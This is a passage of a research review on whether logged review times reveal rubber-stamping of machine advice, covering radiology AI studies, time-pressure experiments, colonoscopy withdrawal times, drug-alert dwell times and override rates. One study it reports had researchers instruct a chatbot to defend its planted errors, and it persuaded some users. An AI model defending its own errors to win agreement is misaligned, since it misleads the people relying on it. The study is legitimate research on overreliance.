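| Shin and colleagues | Chest X-rays | 14.8 s (mean) | 13.3 s (mean) | From opening the image to transcribing the report |
| Kim and colleagues | Chest X-rays | 14 s (median) | 19 s (median) | From opening to closing the report |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Chest X-rays | About 2.8 min (mean, all conditions) | 4% longer | Active time, including probability estimates for many conditions |
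| Obaro and colleagues | Bowel CT, normal scans | 30.5 min (mean) | Not studied | From signing the previous report to signing this one |

The first row is from *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The six radiologists had to draw a box around each lesion, but in the session with AI they only had to adjust one the software had already drawn. Some of the three seconds saved may therefore have been drawing time rather than thinking time.

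An earlier mammography study found that reading took 63 seconds without AI and 72 with it, several times as long as in the Swedish experiment. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues point out that they stopped timing at the decision, before the radiologist described the findings or wrote the report. Their readers also had no previous mammograms to compare, so they could see all the images at once.

Counting the extra tasks also changes how large the effect of AI looks. Cutting 21 seconds to 13 is a 38% reduction. If every reading had included another 42 seconds of comparing old images and writing, the times would have been 63 and 55 seconds, a 13% reduction. If AI had also led radiologists to describe more findings, the total could have risen even though they reached each decision faster.

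Researchers also have to decide which times to discard. Shin and colleagues excluded readings longer than 51 seconds, about 12% of the total, and the health screening study excluded those over two minutes. Both rules remove interrupted readings, but also some slow and careful ones. Obaro and colleagues excluded times over an hour and also those under five minutes, assuming that in the short ones the radiologist had read the scan earlier and was only signing the report. That was probably true of most of them, but the rule also excluded any scan that a radiologist skimmed in four minutes.

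The ACR Bulletin describes a Florida lawsuit about a patient who died after a radiologist overlooked bleeding around the brain. The computer log showed that the radiologist had spent 6 minutes 27 seconds on 691 images of the head and neck. The family's lawyer presented this as half a second per image, and the initial parties settled for $2 million.

Radiologists scroll through a CT scan much as one watches a film, looking for changes from one image to the next, so spending half a second per image does not necessarily mean they are careless. If the scanner had divided the same head into slices half as thick, the radiologist would have had twice as many images and, in the same total reading time, half as long for each. Time per scan is a better measure, although there is no professional standard for how long it should be.

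### The same images with and without AI

Difficulty is easiest to control for when the same radiologists read the same images twice, once with AI and once without. In the ultrasound study, reading time halved with AI, and sensitivity did not change significantly (94% without AI, 96% with it). Some of that study's researchers worked for the company that makes the software. In *Validation of a Deep Learning Model for Detecting Chest Pathologies*, three readers' average time per chest X-ray fell from 13.4 to 10.6 seconds with AI, and their sensitivity improved.

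In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (Goh, Du and colleagues, 2025), 17 radiologists in Singapore read 500 mammograms with and without AI. AI saved time mainly on normal and benign cases. It raised the sensitivity of senior trainees from 55% to 64% and that of junior trainees from 57% to 62%. The sensitivity of fully qualified consultants rose only from 69% to 71%, which could have been chance.

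Some of the time saved in these experiments may be due to practice. In the Singapore, ultrasound and Swedish studies, everyone read the images without AI first and with it later. Agarwal and colleagues, who varied the order, found that participants became faster as they got used to the program. In the aneurysm study, radiologists used AI for half the scans in each session, which avoided most of this problem and makes the reduction from 179 to 136 seconds more convincing.

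The size of the time saving did not predict the change in missed findings. Readers of ultrasound images saved the most time and missed about as many cancers as before. The Swedish readers saved 38% and missed more cancers, while the aneurysm readers saved 24% and missed fewer aneurysms. How the software compares with the reader is a better guide. The Swedish software caught fewer cancers than the radiologists did alone, and using it made them miss more. The Singapore software was better than the trainees at telling cancers from healthy cases, and it helped them.

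For cases of equal difficulty, a shorter reading time is a warning sign mainly when the reader works faster with the same information, as in the 2015 experiment. AI also changes the information, so a shorter reading with AI may be better or worse than a longer one without it. Even without AI, a radiologist's usual speed only weakly predicted detection in the bowel study.

Acceptance of AI can also change while reading times stay the same. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026), a study of more than 100,000 scans for blood clots in the lungs, radiologists went from rejecting 30% of the software's positive findings to rejecting 12%, while their speed remained stable. The paper interprets its results as active judgement rather than passive acceptance. Radiologists may have learned when the software was right, or become less willing to contradict it. Distinguishing between these explanations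 would require checking whether the findings they had stopped rejecting were real clots.

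## Experiments on time and the acceptance of wrong advice

When radiologists started using AI, both their reading times and the information they saw changed. An experimenter can vary only the time while giving everyone the same kind of advice. The experimenter also knows which advice is wrong, and so can measure how much of it people accept.

### Less time to decide

Swaroop and colleagues asked people recruited online to prescribe medicines to sick aliens. Each alien came with symptoms and rules linking symptoms to medicines, so participants could work out the answer by logic alone. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a correct but inferior one (worth half marks) 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. The study defined overreliance as giving the AI's answer when that answer was wrong or inferior.

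The time pressure came from two on-screen timers, one for the whole session and one that counted down from 60 seconds for each alien, but participants could take longer. In the second experiment, some of the 316 participants saw the timers throughout a 20-minute session and the others never saw them.

| Assistance | Time per alien, no timers | Time per alien, timers | Faulty advice accepted, no timers | Faulty advice accepted, timers | Score, no timers | Score, timers |
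|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 86 s | 44 s | – | – | 66% | 51% |
| Advice shown first | 76 s | 41 s | 41% | 59% | 77% | 74% |
| Own answer first, then advice | 79 s | 55 s | 36% | 44% | 79% | 76% |
| Random mix of the three | 76 s | 54 s | 50% | 44% | 73% | 73% |

Among people who saw the advice first, the timers cut the average time by almost half and raised acceptance of faulty advice from 41% to 59%. Because the timers were randomly assigned, this is good evidence that hurrying people can cause overreliance.

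But their scores barely fell. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 70%, while people working under the timers without AI scored 51%. Relying more on the AI was therefore a sensible way to cope with the time pressure in this task.

An earlier experiment with 159 people found no significant increase when the advice came first (51% without timers, 56% with them). Participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers, and those who had worked under timers stayed fast after the timers were removed. If employees behave the same way, they might not slow down immediately after a quota is dropped, although a 20-minute session is weak evidence for that.

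In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested whether more time helps people avoid anchoring, the tendency to start from the first answer they see and adjust too little. They recruited 47 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to predict whether students would pass a class. Participants saw ten facts about each student, such as past failures and weekly hours of study. They practised on 15 students and were told that the AI was 85% accurate. They then judged 36 more with the AI's prediction on the screen, nine each at 10, 15, 20 and 25 seconds.

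For eight of the 36 students, the researchers reversed a correct prediction, creating errors that participants should have been able to spot. Participants disagreed with 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. Each person saw only two reversed predictions at each time limit, so each percentage comes from at most 94 decisions. Disagreement rose by an estimated one percentage point or so per extra second, with a confidence interval from 0.1 to 1.8.

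More time seems to have helped participants only with errors they knew enough to recognise. The accuracy figures imply that the AI made about seven mistakes of its own among the other 28 predictions. Participants disagreed with only about 10% of those 28, or roughly three, at every time limit, so fifteen more seconds with the same ten facts made no visible difference. Even if all their disagreements were justified, they accepted most of the seven mistakes.

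Rastogi and colleagues also set out when extra time pays off overall. For a yes-or-no decision:

share of decisions correct = (AI accuracy × share of correct advice accepted) + (AI error rate × share of wrong advice rejected)

If the AI is right 95% of the time and extra time raises the rejection of wrong advice from 48% to 67%, overall accuracy rises by just under one percentage point. That gain disappears if the extra time also leads reviewers to reject one more in every hundred correct recommendations. The researchers therefore proposed giving people more time where the AI is least confident. They tested this in a second experiment, with 25 seconds for low-confidence predictions and 10 for the rest. Overall performance was about the same as with other ways of dividing the time, but people who also saw the AI's confidence were better at rejecting its wrong low-confidence predictions.

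Two other experiments also found that people did worse with less time. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) describes one by Tatasciore and Loft, in which people accepted or rejected automated advice on which unmanned vehicle to send on a mission. They noticed fewer of the errors in the advice when they had 12 seconds rather than 25. In the other, by Rieger and Manzey, people had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to screen each X-ray of luggage. Time pressure made them perform worse both with and without automated advice, so some of the harm from haste does not come from deferring to a machine.

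*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports a smaller change in a pathology task. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its answer), average reliance was 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it. That measure combines reliance on good and bad advice, so it is weaker evidence about overreliance.

### Pressure before and after the advice

Time pressure can also make people less likely to follow an AI's advice. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) gave participants spatial reasoning and counting tasks. Participants answered alone, saw the AI's suggestion and then gave a final answer, with separate time limits for the first and final answers. They were more likely to follow the AI when they had longer for the final answer. The effect of the time allowed for the first answer depended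 on the task.

Anchoring could explain why these results differ from the others. People who see the advice first start from the machine's answer and need time to move away from it, while people who have already answered start from their own answer and need time to be persuaded. A very short time after the advice appears would then suggest blind acceptance in the first case and stubbornness in the second. This explanation doesn't fit the alien task, where people who answered first also accepted slightly more faulty advice under time pressure. But the timers in that task covered both stages, so the pressure may have weakened the first answer too.

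### Whether longer decisions are more independent

In ordinary work, people mostly choose how long to spend on each item, and they often slow down because an item is difficult. Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, studied 18 clinicians who, with suggestions from software, marked concepts such as procedures in medical notes and matched them to standard labels. According to Swaroop and colleagues, the clinicians spent longer on items with wrong suggestions, but the clinicians and software together were still less accurate on those items than on items with correct suggestions.

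The clinicians may have sensed a problem without knowing the right answer. The software may also have erred mostly on hard items, which take longer anyway. In both cases, a long review time would be a sign of trouble, but it would not show that the reviewer had resolved it.

Levy and colleagues found that when the software filled in all its suggestions in advance, clinicians accepted some improper ones and took less initiative in adding their own annotations. A log of review times could not reveal the missing annotations, because there was no recommendation to review in those places.

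Resisting wrong advice seems to take time. In *Automated decision aids* (2023), people judged whether aircraft were on course to come too close to each other. When they gave the correct answer despite wrong advice, they were slower than on matched decisions without advice. A tight deadline could therefore cut off the decisions in which someone was about to overrule the machine.

But the difference can be too small to be useful. In their first X-ray experiment, van Maanen and colleagues found that people took only 125 milliseconds longer over wrong advice than over correct advice. In the second, participants agreed with 84% of the correct advice and 22% of the wrong advice, but their response times did not reliably differ between the two, so the times would not have shown how well they told good advice from bad.

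*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) reports the most detailed test of the link between time and independence. Fifty-two people diagnosed a fictional disease in creatures made of blocks. A creature was ill if it had at least two of the listed symptoms. Participants judged 40 images alone, then judged the same images in a different order with advice from an AI that was correct on 28 of them. Pilot studies suggested that people did not notice the repetition, so the first round records what each person thought without the advice.

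In Johnson's experiment, the 28 participants in the high-stakes group read that the disease was life-threatening and that they would start to lose a £4.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below 90%. The other 24 read that it was mild, and would start to lose a £1.50 bonus only if their accuracy fell below 75%. With AI support, the high-stakes group took longer per decision but was no more accurate and accepted more of the wrong advice.

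Johnson then looked only at cases where a person's unaided answer had differed from the AI's. In the low-stakes group, people kept their own answers more often when they decided more slowly, whether or not those answers were right. When a decision was one standard deviation slower than average, the odds of keeping a correct answer against wrong advice were 3.09 times as high, and the odds of switching from a wrong answer to correct advice were 0.58 times as high. Starting from that group's typical rates, this would raise the rate of resisting wrong advice from 42% to 69% and lower the rate of accepting correct advice from 61% to 48%.

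In the high-stakes group, the link between time and resistance to wrong advice disappeared. Johnson says these participants deferred more to wrong advice the longer they took, but the published estimates don't support this. The odds ratio of 3.09 has to be multiplied by 0.32 for the high-stakes group, which gives almost exactly 1, meaning no relationship. People in that group may have spent the extra time worrying about the bonus or doubting themselves.

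The result needs repeating with more people. Both groups rated the task's importance at a median of 5 out of 5, so it is unclear how far the high-stakes group felt that more was at stake. Even so, an employer who sees review times rise after a warning about serious consequences should not assume that the reviewers have become harder to mislead.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people responded much more slowly when a language model justified its prediction in an extremely persuasive way, but their overall accuracy did not change. Timing started only once the whole explanation had appeared, so it excluded any reading people did while the words were appearing.

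People who decide faster do not necessarily accept more wrong advice. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, people decided faster and accepted more correct advice when the aid was more reliable, but they rejected wrong advice at about the same rate.

### Making people wait or answer first

*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested "cognitive forcing functions", designs that interrupt quick acceptance to make people think about the AI's advice. One had people give their own answer before seeing the AI's, and another showed the AI's answer only on request. These designs significantly reduced overreliance compared with showing the recommendation with only an explanation.

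The benefit was largest for people with a high "need for cognition", meaning that they enjoy effortful thinking. The people least inclined to check therefore gained the least from designs meant to make them check. People also tended to trust and like a system less when they performed better with it, which could make such designs unpopular at work.

In the alien experiment, answering first under time pressure cut the acceptance of faulty advice from 59% to 44% and added 14 seconds per alien. Scores rose by only two percentage points, which could have been chance. Participants presumably rejected some good advice too. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that pattern when it compared ways of presenting advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. The designs changed how often people followed the AI, but not how well they told its correct advice from its mistakes.

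The effect also varied between people. Swaroop and colleagues divided their participants into the half who overrelied more and the half who overrelied less. On hard questions under time pressure, answering first raised the accuracy of the more reliant half from 55% to 70%, but it slowed the other half down without making them noticeably more accurate. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that requiring reviewers to answer first could help some of them a lot and only delay the rest.

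None of this shows that waiting alone is enough. The students experiment comes closest to testing that, because participants could not move on until the allotted time had run out. But those with 25 seconds both had more time and had to wait longer, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Only 15 of the 47 said they frequently used all their time, while 24 said occasionally and eight said rarely or never. A log of the time each student's data stayed on the screen would have recorded the full 25 seconds for all of them.

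### Checking after accepting

When programmers accept suggested code before testing it, the recorded review time leaves out the testing. A programmer who accepts a suggestion in one second and then tests the code for five minutes has a recorded review time of one second. Another who looks at the suggestion for 20 seconds and never runs the code would appear more careful in the log.

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), Liu, Zhou and colleagues recorded the clicks, scrolling and keystrokes of 77 people who used a chatbot to rank survival equipment, summarise an article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had planted plausible errors in the chatbot's answers, and they counted how many remained in the finished summaries and travel plans.

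In the travel task, people who overrelied heavily on the chatbot copied and pasted text five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and did not edit it. People who overrelied little pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes revised the text afterwards. Measuring only the time before pasting would have missed these revisions, which distinguished the second group from the first.

Liu and colleagues also cite CUPS, a study of programmers by Mozannar and colleagues, which proposes excessive time spent as a possible sign of overreliance. This reverses the usual argument, which treats short review times as the sign. Someone who accepts poor code too readily may spend a long time repairing it.

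To judge how carefully reviewers check reversible decisions, an auditor would have to keep measuring review time until the result takes effect and count edits and reversals.

### Predicting overreliance from logs

A fuller record of what people do might indicate overreliance better than time alone. Liu and colleagues divided their logs into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds and used software to group similar sequences of actions. Some groups came mostly from people who overrelied a lot, and others mostly from people who overrelied little. Reading the task carefully at the start was associated with low overreliance, and switching to the chatbot before every ranking with high overreliance.

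Nine people paused for a long time over the survival ranking and then wrote to the chatbot, a pattern that appeared only in groups with high overreliance. This contradicts the idea that hesitation is a sign of scrutiny. Some of them had doubted the chatbot's answer and challenged it, but the researchers had instructed it to defend its errors, and one participant reported that "it convinced me". These people overrelied on the advice without rubber-stamping it, because they examined it before accepting it.

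The researchers concluded that they had too little data to build a predictive model. Their 15-minute limits may also have caused some of the hurried behaviour they observed.

*Offloading Score* (2026) illustrates how weak such predictions can be. It used records of people working with an AI tool on software to estimate how much of the work they had handed over, then tested how well they understood the resulting system. The correlation was −0.145, so the score accounted for about 2% of the variation in understanding. The best rival measure had a correlation of −0.101. The study tested understanding rather than the ability to spot wrong advice, but its score was purpose-built and used much more information than time alone.

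Swaroop and colleagues report a highly significant tendency for people who overrelied more to answer faster. But the correlations they give, −0.04 with the timers and −0.02 without them, are practically zero and could not be significant with so few people. The figures may be regression slopes labelled as correlations. Until this discrepancy is resolved, the result supports at most the direction of the link, not its strength.

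Past behaviour was a better guide than speed. In the same experiment, whether someone was in the more reliant half during the first ten minutes helped to predict their group in the last ten. The published statistics suggest that this would classify roughly two thirds of people correctly, compared with half by guessing. An organisation that plants known errors could use the same approach with its own reviewers, measuring overreliance directly instead of inferring it from speed.

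Evidence-accumulation models, such as the drift-diffusion model, can extract more information from response times, but they need a lot of data. In *Inhibitory Cognitive Control Allows Automated Advice to Improve Accuracy While Minimizing Misuse*, 24 people each made 2,400 decisions about aircraft.

*A race to belief* (2025) fitted a drift-diffusion model to people's choice between consulting an AI and consulting a human. People tended towards the AI on factual matters and towards humans on social ones. The estimated starting point was 0.52, almost halfway between the two options, so people began with little preference for either. The model explains whom people consult, which comes before deciding whether a particular piece of advice is wrong.

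What reviewers do with their time may matter more than how long they take. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends recording whether users click on sources and ask follow-up questions, since relying heavily on an AI while verifying little may be a warning sign. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, people gathered information in steps to find a hostile ship among others. Those who took more steps were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.47, which accounts for about 22% of the variance in accuracy between people. Extra time in this task brought new evidence, unlike time spent looking at the same screen again. An automated aid reduced the average from 20 steps to 16 while accuracy rose, so even a count of steps is of little use to an auditor who doesn't know what help people had.

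### Online participants and trained analysts

Most of these participants were online workers or students who had learned the task minutes earlier, and trained people may resist wrong advice better. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online participants on decisions about tutoring. When the AI gave only its verdict, the tutors made the wrong decision on 66% of the items where the AI was wrong, and the online participants did so on 76%. When the AI gave only its reasoning, the two groups did not differ significantly.

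In the experiment closest to military targeting, Salatino and colleagues had 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy play drone operators who decided whether to attack. Participants had either 4 or 15 seconds per decision, with or without advice from an AI. The researchers reported no effect of the time limit on how often participants attacked. Averaged over both limits, participants attacked in 96% of the scenarios where an attack was clearly justified and 2% of those where it clearly was not. The analysis did not compare decisions after correct and incorrect advice, so it can't show whether the shorter limit increased overreliance.

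It did find that people felt less responsible when they were hurried. On a scale from −100 to 100, the average rating was 73 with 15 seconds and 71 with four. Working with the AI lowered the rating more, from 75 to 69. These changes are small and come from a simulation where nobody could die, so they are weak evidence of how an officer would feel after months of real strikes.

The machines in these experiments also erred far more often than most organisations would tolerate. The AI was right about 70% of the time in the alien and block-creature tasks and on only 58% of the test items in the students task. Researchers need frequent errors to measure anything in a short session, but frequent errors also keep people alert. In *Automated decision aids*, advice influenced people's choices more when the aid was 95% reliable than when it was 75% reliable. The other experiments may therefore underestimate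 how readily an analyst follows a machine that has been right all week.

Extra time could also help an analyst more than it helped these participants, who mostly had everything they needed on one screen. An analyst can use the time to open another database, telephone a colleague or ask for a newer photograph. The finding that 15 more seconds help somewhat therefore does not show how much another five minutes would help someone who can get new evidence.

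Finally, the usual quality checks remove some of the behaviour most relevant to rubber-stamping. Swaroop and colleagues excluded people who spent less than three seconds on at least three questions, and Johnson excluded seven of 60 for low engagement. Researchers do this because such people reveal little about how anyone weighs advice. But an auditor wants to find reviewers who approve items in under three seconds, and these experiments mostly describe people who were making an effort.

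## Monitoring review time and setting minimum times

An organisation that suspects its reviewers of rushing can track how long they take or require a minimum time for each item. Doctors who perform colonoscopies have worked under both arrangements. A hurried colonoscopy, like a hurried review, rarely has an immediate consequence, because most screening examinations find no dangerous growths. The doctors have no machine recommendation to approve, but researchers can count what they find to test whether slower examinations are better.

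### Withdrawal time in colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a flexible camera to the far end of the large bowel and then inspects the bowel wall while pulling the camera back out. The withdrawal time is how long this second stage takes. Screening aims mainly to find and remove adenomas, growths that can become cancerous.

Barclay and colleagues studied 12 experienced doctors at an Illinois practice over 2,053 screening colonoscopies (*Colonoscopic withdrawal times and adenoma detection during screening colonoscopy*, 2006). When the doctors removed nothing, their withdrawal times ranged from 3.1 to 16.8 minutes. Those who averaged at least six minutes found abnormal growths in 28.3% of patients, compared with 11.8% for the faster doctors.

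According to NEJM Journal Watch, American professional bodies set an official benchmark for doctors to average at least six minutes of withdrawal time in colonoscopies where they took no tissue. They also advised doctors to find adenomas in at least 25% of men and 15% of women. *Association Between Colonoscopy Withdrawal Time and Adenoma Detection* (Khader, Artoul and colleagues, 2026) reports that two of the American societies raised the recommended average to eight minutes in 2024.

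In *Effect of institution-wide policy of colonoscopy withdrawal time*, Sawhney and colleagues (2008) tested whether a minimum withdrawal time improves polyp detection. Their institution asked all 42 of its doctors to spend at least seven minutes on withdrawal. Over 23,910 colonoscopies, compliance rose from 65% to almost 100%, but doctors did not find more polyps of any size per examination.

Together, the two studies suggest that a long withdrawal time can be a sign of a careful doctor, but that requiring one does not make other doctors careful. Looking thoroughly takes time, but a doctor who only has to meet a seven-minute minimum can also meet it by pausing.

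The policy may also have changed examination times too little to have a visible effect. About two thirds of the examinations already met the target. If each of the others had become two minutes longer, the average examination time would have risen by only 42 seconds.

### Trials that changed the time

Later experiments found that extra time can itself improve detection. In a trial described by NEJM Journal Watch, four highly skilled doctors examined 200 patients, taking either three or six minutes for the withdrawal. A second withdrawal, lasting six minutes, showed that they had missed 48% of adenomas at three minutes and 23% at six. Because the times were randomly assigned, the difference can't be explained by careful doctors choosing to work slowly.

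*Impact of 9-Minute Withdrawal Time on the Adenoma Detection Rate* (2020) describes a larger trial, in which 1,027 patients had either a six-minute or a nine-minute withdrawal. Doctors found adenomas in 27.1% of the six-minute group and 36.6% of the nine-minute group. Among less experienced doctors, the rates were 23.5% and 36.8%.

Zhao and colleagues gave 733 people both a six-minute and a nine-minute withdrawal, in random order. According to Physician's Weekly, the first withdrawal missed 36.6% of the growths when it lasted six minutes and 14.5% when it lasted nine. This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of the longer withdrawal, because people who had the six-minute withdrawal first then had the nine-minute one, which was better at revealing what the first had missed.

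The way doctors used the time may explain why these trials succeeded where the seven-minute policy failed. In the nine-minute trial, doctors used a timer to pace the withdrawal. Under the seven-minute policy, a nurse recorded the total time at the end, and the institution told doctors how often they had complied. A running timer makes it easier to spread the time over the whole bowel.

Barclay's practice later adopted an eight-minute minimum, with a target of two minutes for each segment of the bowel, according to NEJM Journal Watch. The practice also introduced specific inspection techniques. *Effect of a time-dependent colonoscopic withdrawal protocol on adenoma detection* (2008) reports that the share of patients in whom doctors found abnormal growths rose from 23.5% to 34.7%. Because the time and the techniques changed together, the study can't separate their effects.

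Monitoring can also change behaviour without a new minimum. *Monitoring colonoscopy withdrawal time significantly improves the adenoma detection rate* (Vavricka, Sulz and colleagues, 2016) describes a study at a Swiss hospital where nurses secretly timed seven doctors for four and a half months. The researchers then told the doctors about the timing and continued it for another four and a half months. In examinations where the doctors removed nothing, the median withdrawal time rose from 4.5 to 7.3 minutes. The share of patients with a detected adenoma rose from 21.4% to 36.0%.

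The Swiss doctors knew they were being watched, so they may have looked more carefully as well as longer. The open timing always came second, so other changes at the hospital could have contributed, and the study was too short to show whether the effect lasted. Commenting on the study, NEJM Journal Watch wrote that withdrawal time had shown limited impact as the only quality measure, presumably because doctors' technique has to improve too.

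Khader and colleagues show how easily logged times can exaggerate the benefit of taking longer. They analysed 31,780 colonoscopies performed in Israel in 2025. Doctors found adenomas in 7.7% of the quickest quarter of examinations and 36.5% of the slowest quarter. But removing an adenoma takes time, so finding one makes an examination longer.

Like the researchers who timed readings of bowel scans, Khader and colleagues measured each doctor's pace only in examinations where the doctor found nothing and took no tissue, then compared it with the doctor's detection rate across all patients. The fastest quarter of doctors had an average detection rate of 14.6%, compared with 23.6% for the slowest quarter. Detection rates rose little beyond about seven minutes. Doctors who worked at the same pace still differed widely in how much they found.

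An employer comparing people who review machine recommendations could similarly count only the time they spend on approvals. Otherwise, a reviewer who rejects more items could look slower without reading any more carefully.

### Unread warnings in prescribing software

Hospital software often interrupts doctors with a warning, for instance that two drugs interact dangerously. McDaniel, Burlison and colleagues (2015), in *Alert dwell time*, proposed using the software's logs to measure how long each warning stays open:

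alert dwell time = time when the doctor closes the alert − time when the alert appears

The median review time for 25,965 drug-interaction alerts over three years was 8 seconds. The longest was 4,913 seconds, or about 82 minutes, presumably because the doctor had gone to do something else. Doctors closed the ten most common alerts faster than alerts that appeared only once.

A doctor who dismisses one of these alerts overrides the software's advice against a prescription, which is the opposite of rubber-stamping. But a doctor who closes every alert unread gives the software's advice no more attention than a clerk who approves everything.

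*Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System* (Elias, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) examined 1.2 million alerts at Duke University's hospitals and clinics. Staff closed 67% of the alerts about inpatients in under three seconds. Safety alerts for these patients stayed open for a median of 5.2 seconds.

Whether three seconds is enough depends on the alert. One alert read "Patient's eyes are dilated. Please offer sunglasses." An average adult can read those seven words in under two seconds. Another, about a patient with both a blood-thinning drug and an epidural, had 26 words, which would take about six and a half seconds to read, but a doctor who had seen it before might recognise it from the first few words.

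When Duke introduced an alert about high blood pressure, the median review time fell from 10 seconds in the first two months to 6 seconds in the third. Staff may have stopped reading the alert, or learned where to click. Elias and colleagues suggest that if staff routinely close an alert in under two seconds, the hospital should consider turning it off. On this view, a short review time can be evidence that the recommendation is useless as well as that the reviewer is careless.

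Many warnings turn out to be unnecessary. At the teaching hospital studied in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, doctors overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions. Pharmacists recommended a change in only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed. If those cases were typical, most overrides were acceptable, but about 1,080 of the nearly 34,000 needed attention. A doctor who dismissed every alert unread would usually have been right but would occasionally have put a patient at risk.

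Baysari, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An experimental investigation of the impact of alert frequency and relevance*, tested whether people who spend longer on alerts respond to them better. They asked 127 students to enter prescriptions, with an alert on 10%, 50% or 80% of them. The students then entered another 20 prescriptions, with the same ten alerts for everyone.

| Alerts in the first stage | Median time per alert in the second stage | Correct responses in the second stage |
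|---|---|---|
| 10% of orders | 15.6 s | 86.7% |
| 50% of orders | 10.8 s | 91.1% |
| 80% of orders | 10.2 s | 86.2% |

Students who had seen few alerts took about 50% longer than the others but were no more accurate, and across all responses, time did not predict accuracy. The kind of mistake was more informative than the time taken. Students correctly dismissed irrelevant alerts much more often than they cancelled an order when the alert was right, which would fit a habit of dismissing alerts. But these were students working as quickly as they could, so the result may not apply to experienced doctors.

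### What regulators ask for

The colonoscopy standard specifies a number of minutes, while the data protection regulators discussed earlier describe what a review has to achieve. The EDPS asks organisations to provide "appropriate and sufficient time for review" but sets no minimum in its advice on time. It also recommends regular external audits to check whether reviewers have enough time and information to intervene.

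The ICO's findings on recruitment set neither a time per candidate nor a maximum caseload. Most of the employers it contacted believed their managers were meaningfully involved, but they could not consistently show how they prevented managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applicants. The ICO's draft guidance and the Dutch authority's consultation draft set no number either. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report a median time for complaints but does not set a median they must meet.

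A universal minimum review time would be hard to justify because machine recommendations range from correcting a misread comma to deciding a disputed disability claim. One number would be too long for some reviews and far too short for others. Colonoscopy always involves the same organ, and researchers can compare withdrawal times with what doctors find, yet even its eight-minute standard is an average for each doctor, not a minimum for each patient.

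The ICO also says that helping to design or configure a scoring tool does not count as meaningful involvement in its later decisions. This is stricter than the Ohio court that accepted lawyers' design work in place of individual review, although that court was applying a different law. An employer that can't examine every candidate can instead treat the decisions as solely automated and apply the legal safeguards for them, which is more honest than paying someone to approve the results without reviewing them.

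### Meeting a time target without more scrutiny

Software can easily enforce a minimum review time by disabling the "approve" button for, say, 30 seconds, but it can't make the reviewer use that time. In the experiment on predicting students' results, which made people wait, only about a third of participants said they frequently used all the time they had.

A reviewer can also open several items at once. If someone opens ten, waits five minutes and approves them all, the log will record ten reviews of five minutes each. An auditor can detect this by adding up the review times, which total 50 minutes in a five-minute period. A reviewer who opens one item at a time and reads the news while waiting is harder to detect.

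Even honest compliance with a minimum time can do harm if the workload stays the same. Suppose a reviewer has eight hours for 200 easy items and 40 hard ones. If the easy items take a minute each, seven minutes remain for each hard one. A minimum of 90 seconds per item would cut that to four and a half minutes, over a third less time for the cases most likely to contain a subtle error.

If only rejections require a written reason, a tired reviewer can save effort by approving. An organisation could remove this incentive by asking for a short reason for approvals as well, though reviewers can copy and paste reasons.

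### What the override rate adds

The override rate can reveal a problem that review times don't show, because a reviewer who spends five minutes on every item may still never reject one. But the override rate is ambiguous too. Spanish police officers overrode about 5% of VioGén's recommendations, which could mean that they deferred to the system or that they reviewed its recommendations carefully and usually agreed.

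Suppose a system like this gives 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and 50 are wrong. Perfect reviewers would override exactly those 50. Reviewers who overrode 50 at random would correct only two or three of the errors and reverse about 47 sound recommendations. Both groups would have an override rate of 5%.

The override rate is more informative when the organisation also knows how often the machine errs. If the machine is wrong in 20% of cases and reviewers override 5%, they have accepted at least three quarters of its errors. If it is wrong in 1% of cases, the ideal override rate is 1%, and a manager who demanded 5% would be asking reviewers to reject correct recommendations.

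Organisational rules also affect the override rate. In the Polish job centres where managers discouraged or forbade overrides, a low rate would have reflected those instructions, whatever the advisers thought of the classifications.

Comparing override rates between groups of cases can help detect rubber-stamping. Suppose that a machine is wrong in 2% of routine cases and 30% of unusual ones, and reviewers override 2% of both. They might be handling the routine cases perfectly, but they are accepting at least 28 of every 30 errors in the unusual ones. If most cases were routine, this would be hard to see from the overall override rate.

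Hospitals have relied on override rates for years without settling what they mean. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews of alert research. Override rates were among the most common measures, but only three of the reviews reported whether the overrides were appropriate. Ray and colleagues recommend looking for a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an earlier baseline. A hospital using this measure would not mistake sensible dismissals of bad alerts for fatigue.

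### What a useful log contains

A useful log has to connect the time spent with what the reviewer looked at and whether the decision was right.

| What the log records | What it adds to the review time | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Which documents the reviewer opened before deciding | Whether the reviewer looked beyond the recommendation | People can open a document without reading it, or already know what it says |
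| The type and difficulty of the case | Fair comparisons between reviewers and over time | A case labelled routine may contain an unusual problem |
| The machine's confidence, and any answer the reviewer gave before seeing the recommendation | Whether the machine changed the reviewer's mind | The reviewer may give a careless first answer |
| Rejections, edits and later reversals | Whether the reviewer changed anything, including after approval | An accurate machine needs few changes |
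| The results of later checks on a random sample | How many approvals were wrong | The person checking may miss the same errors |

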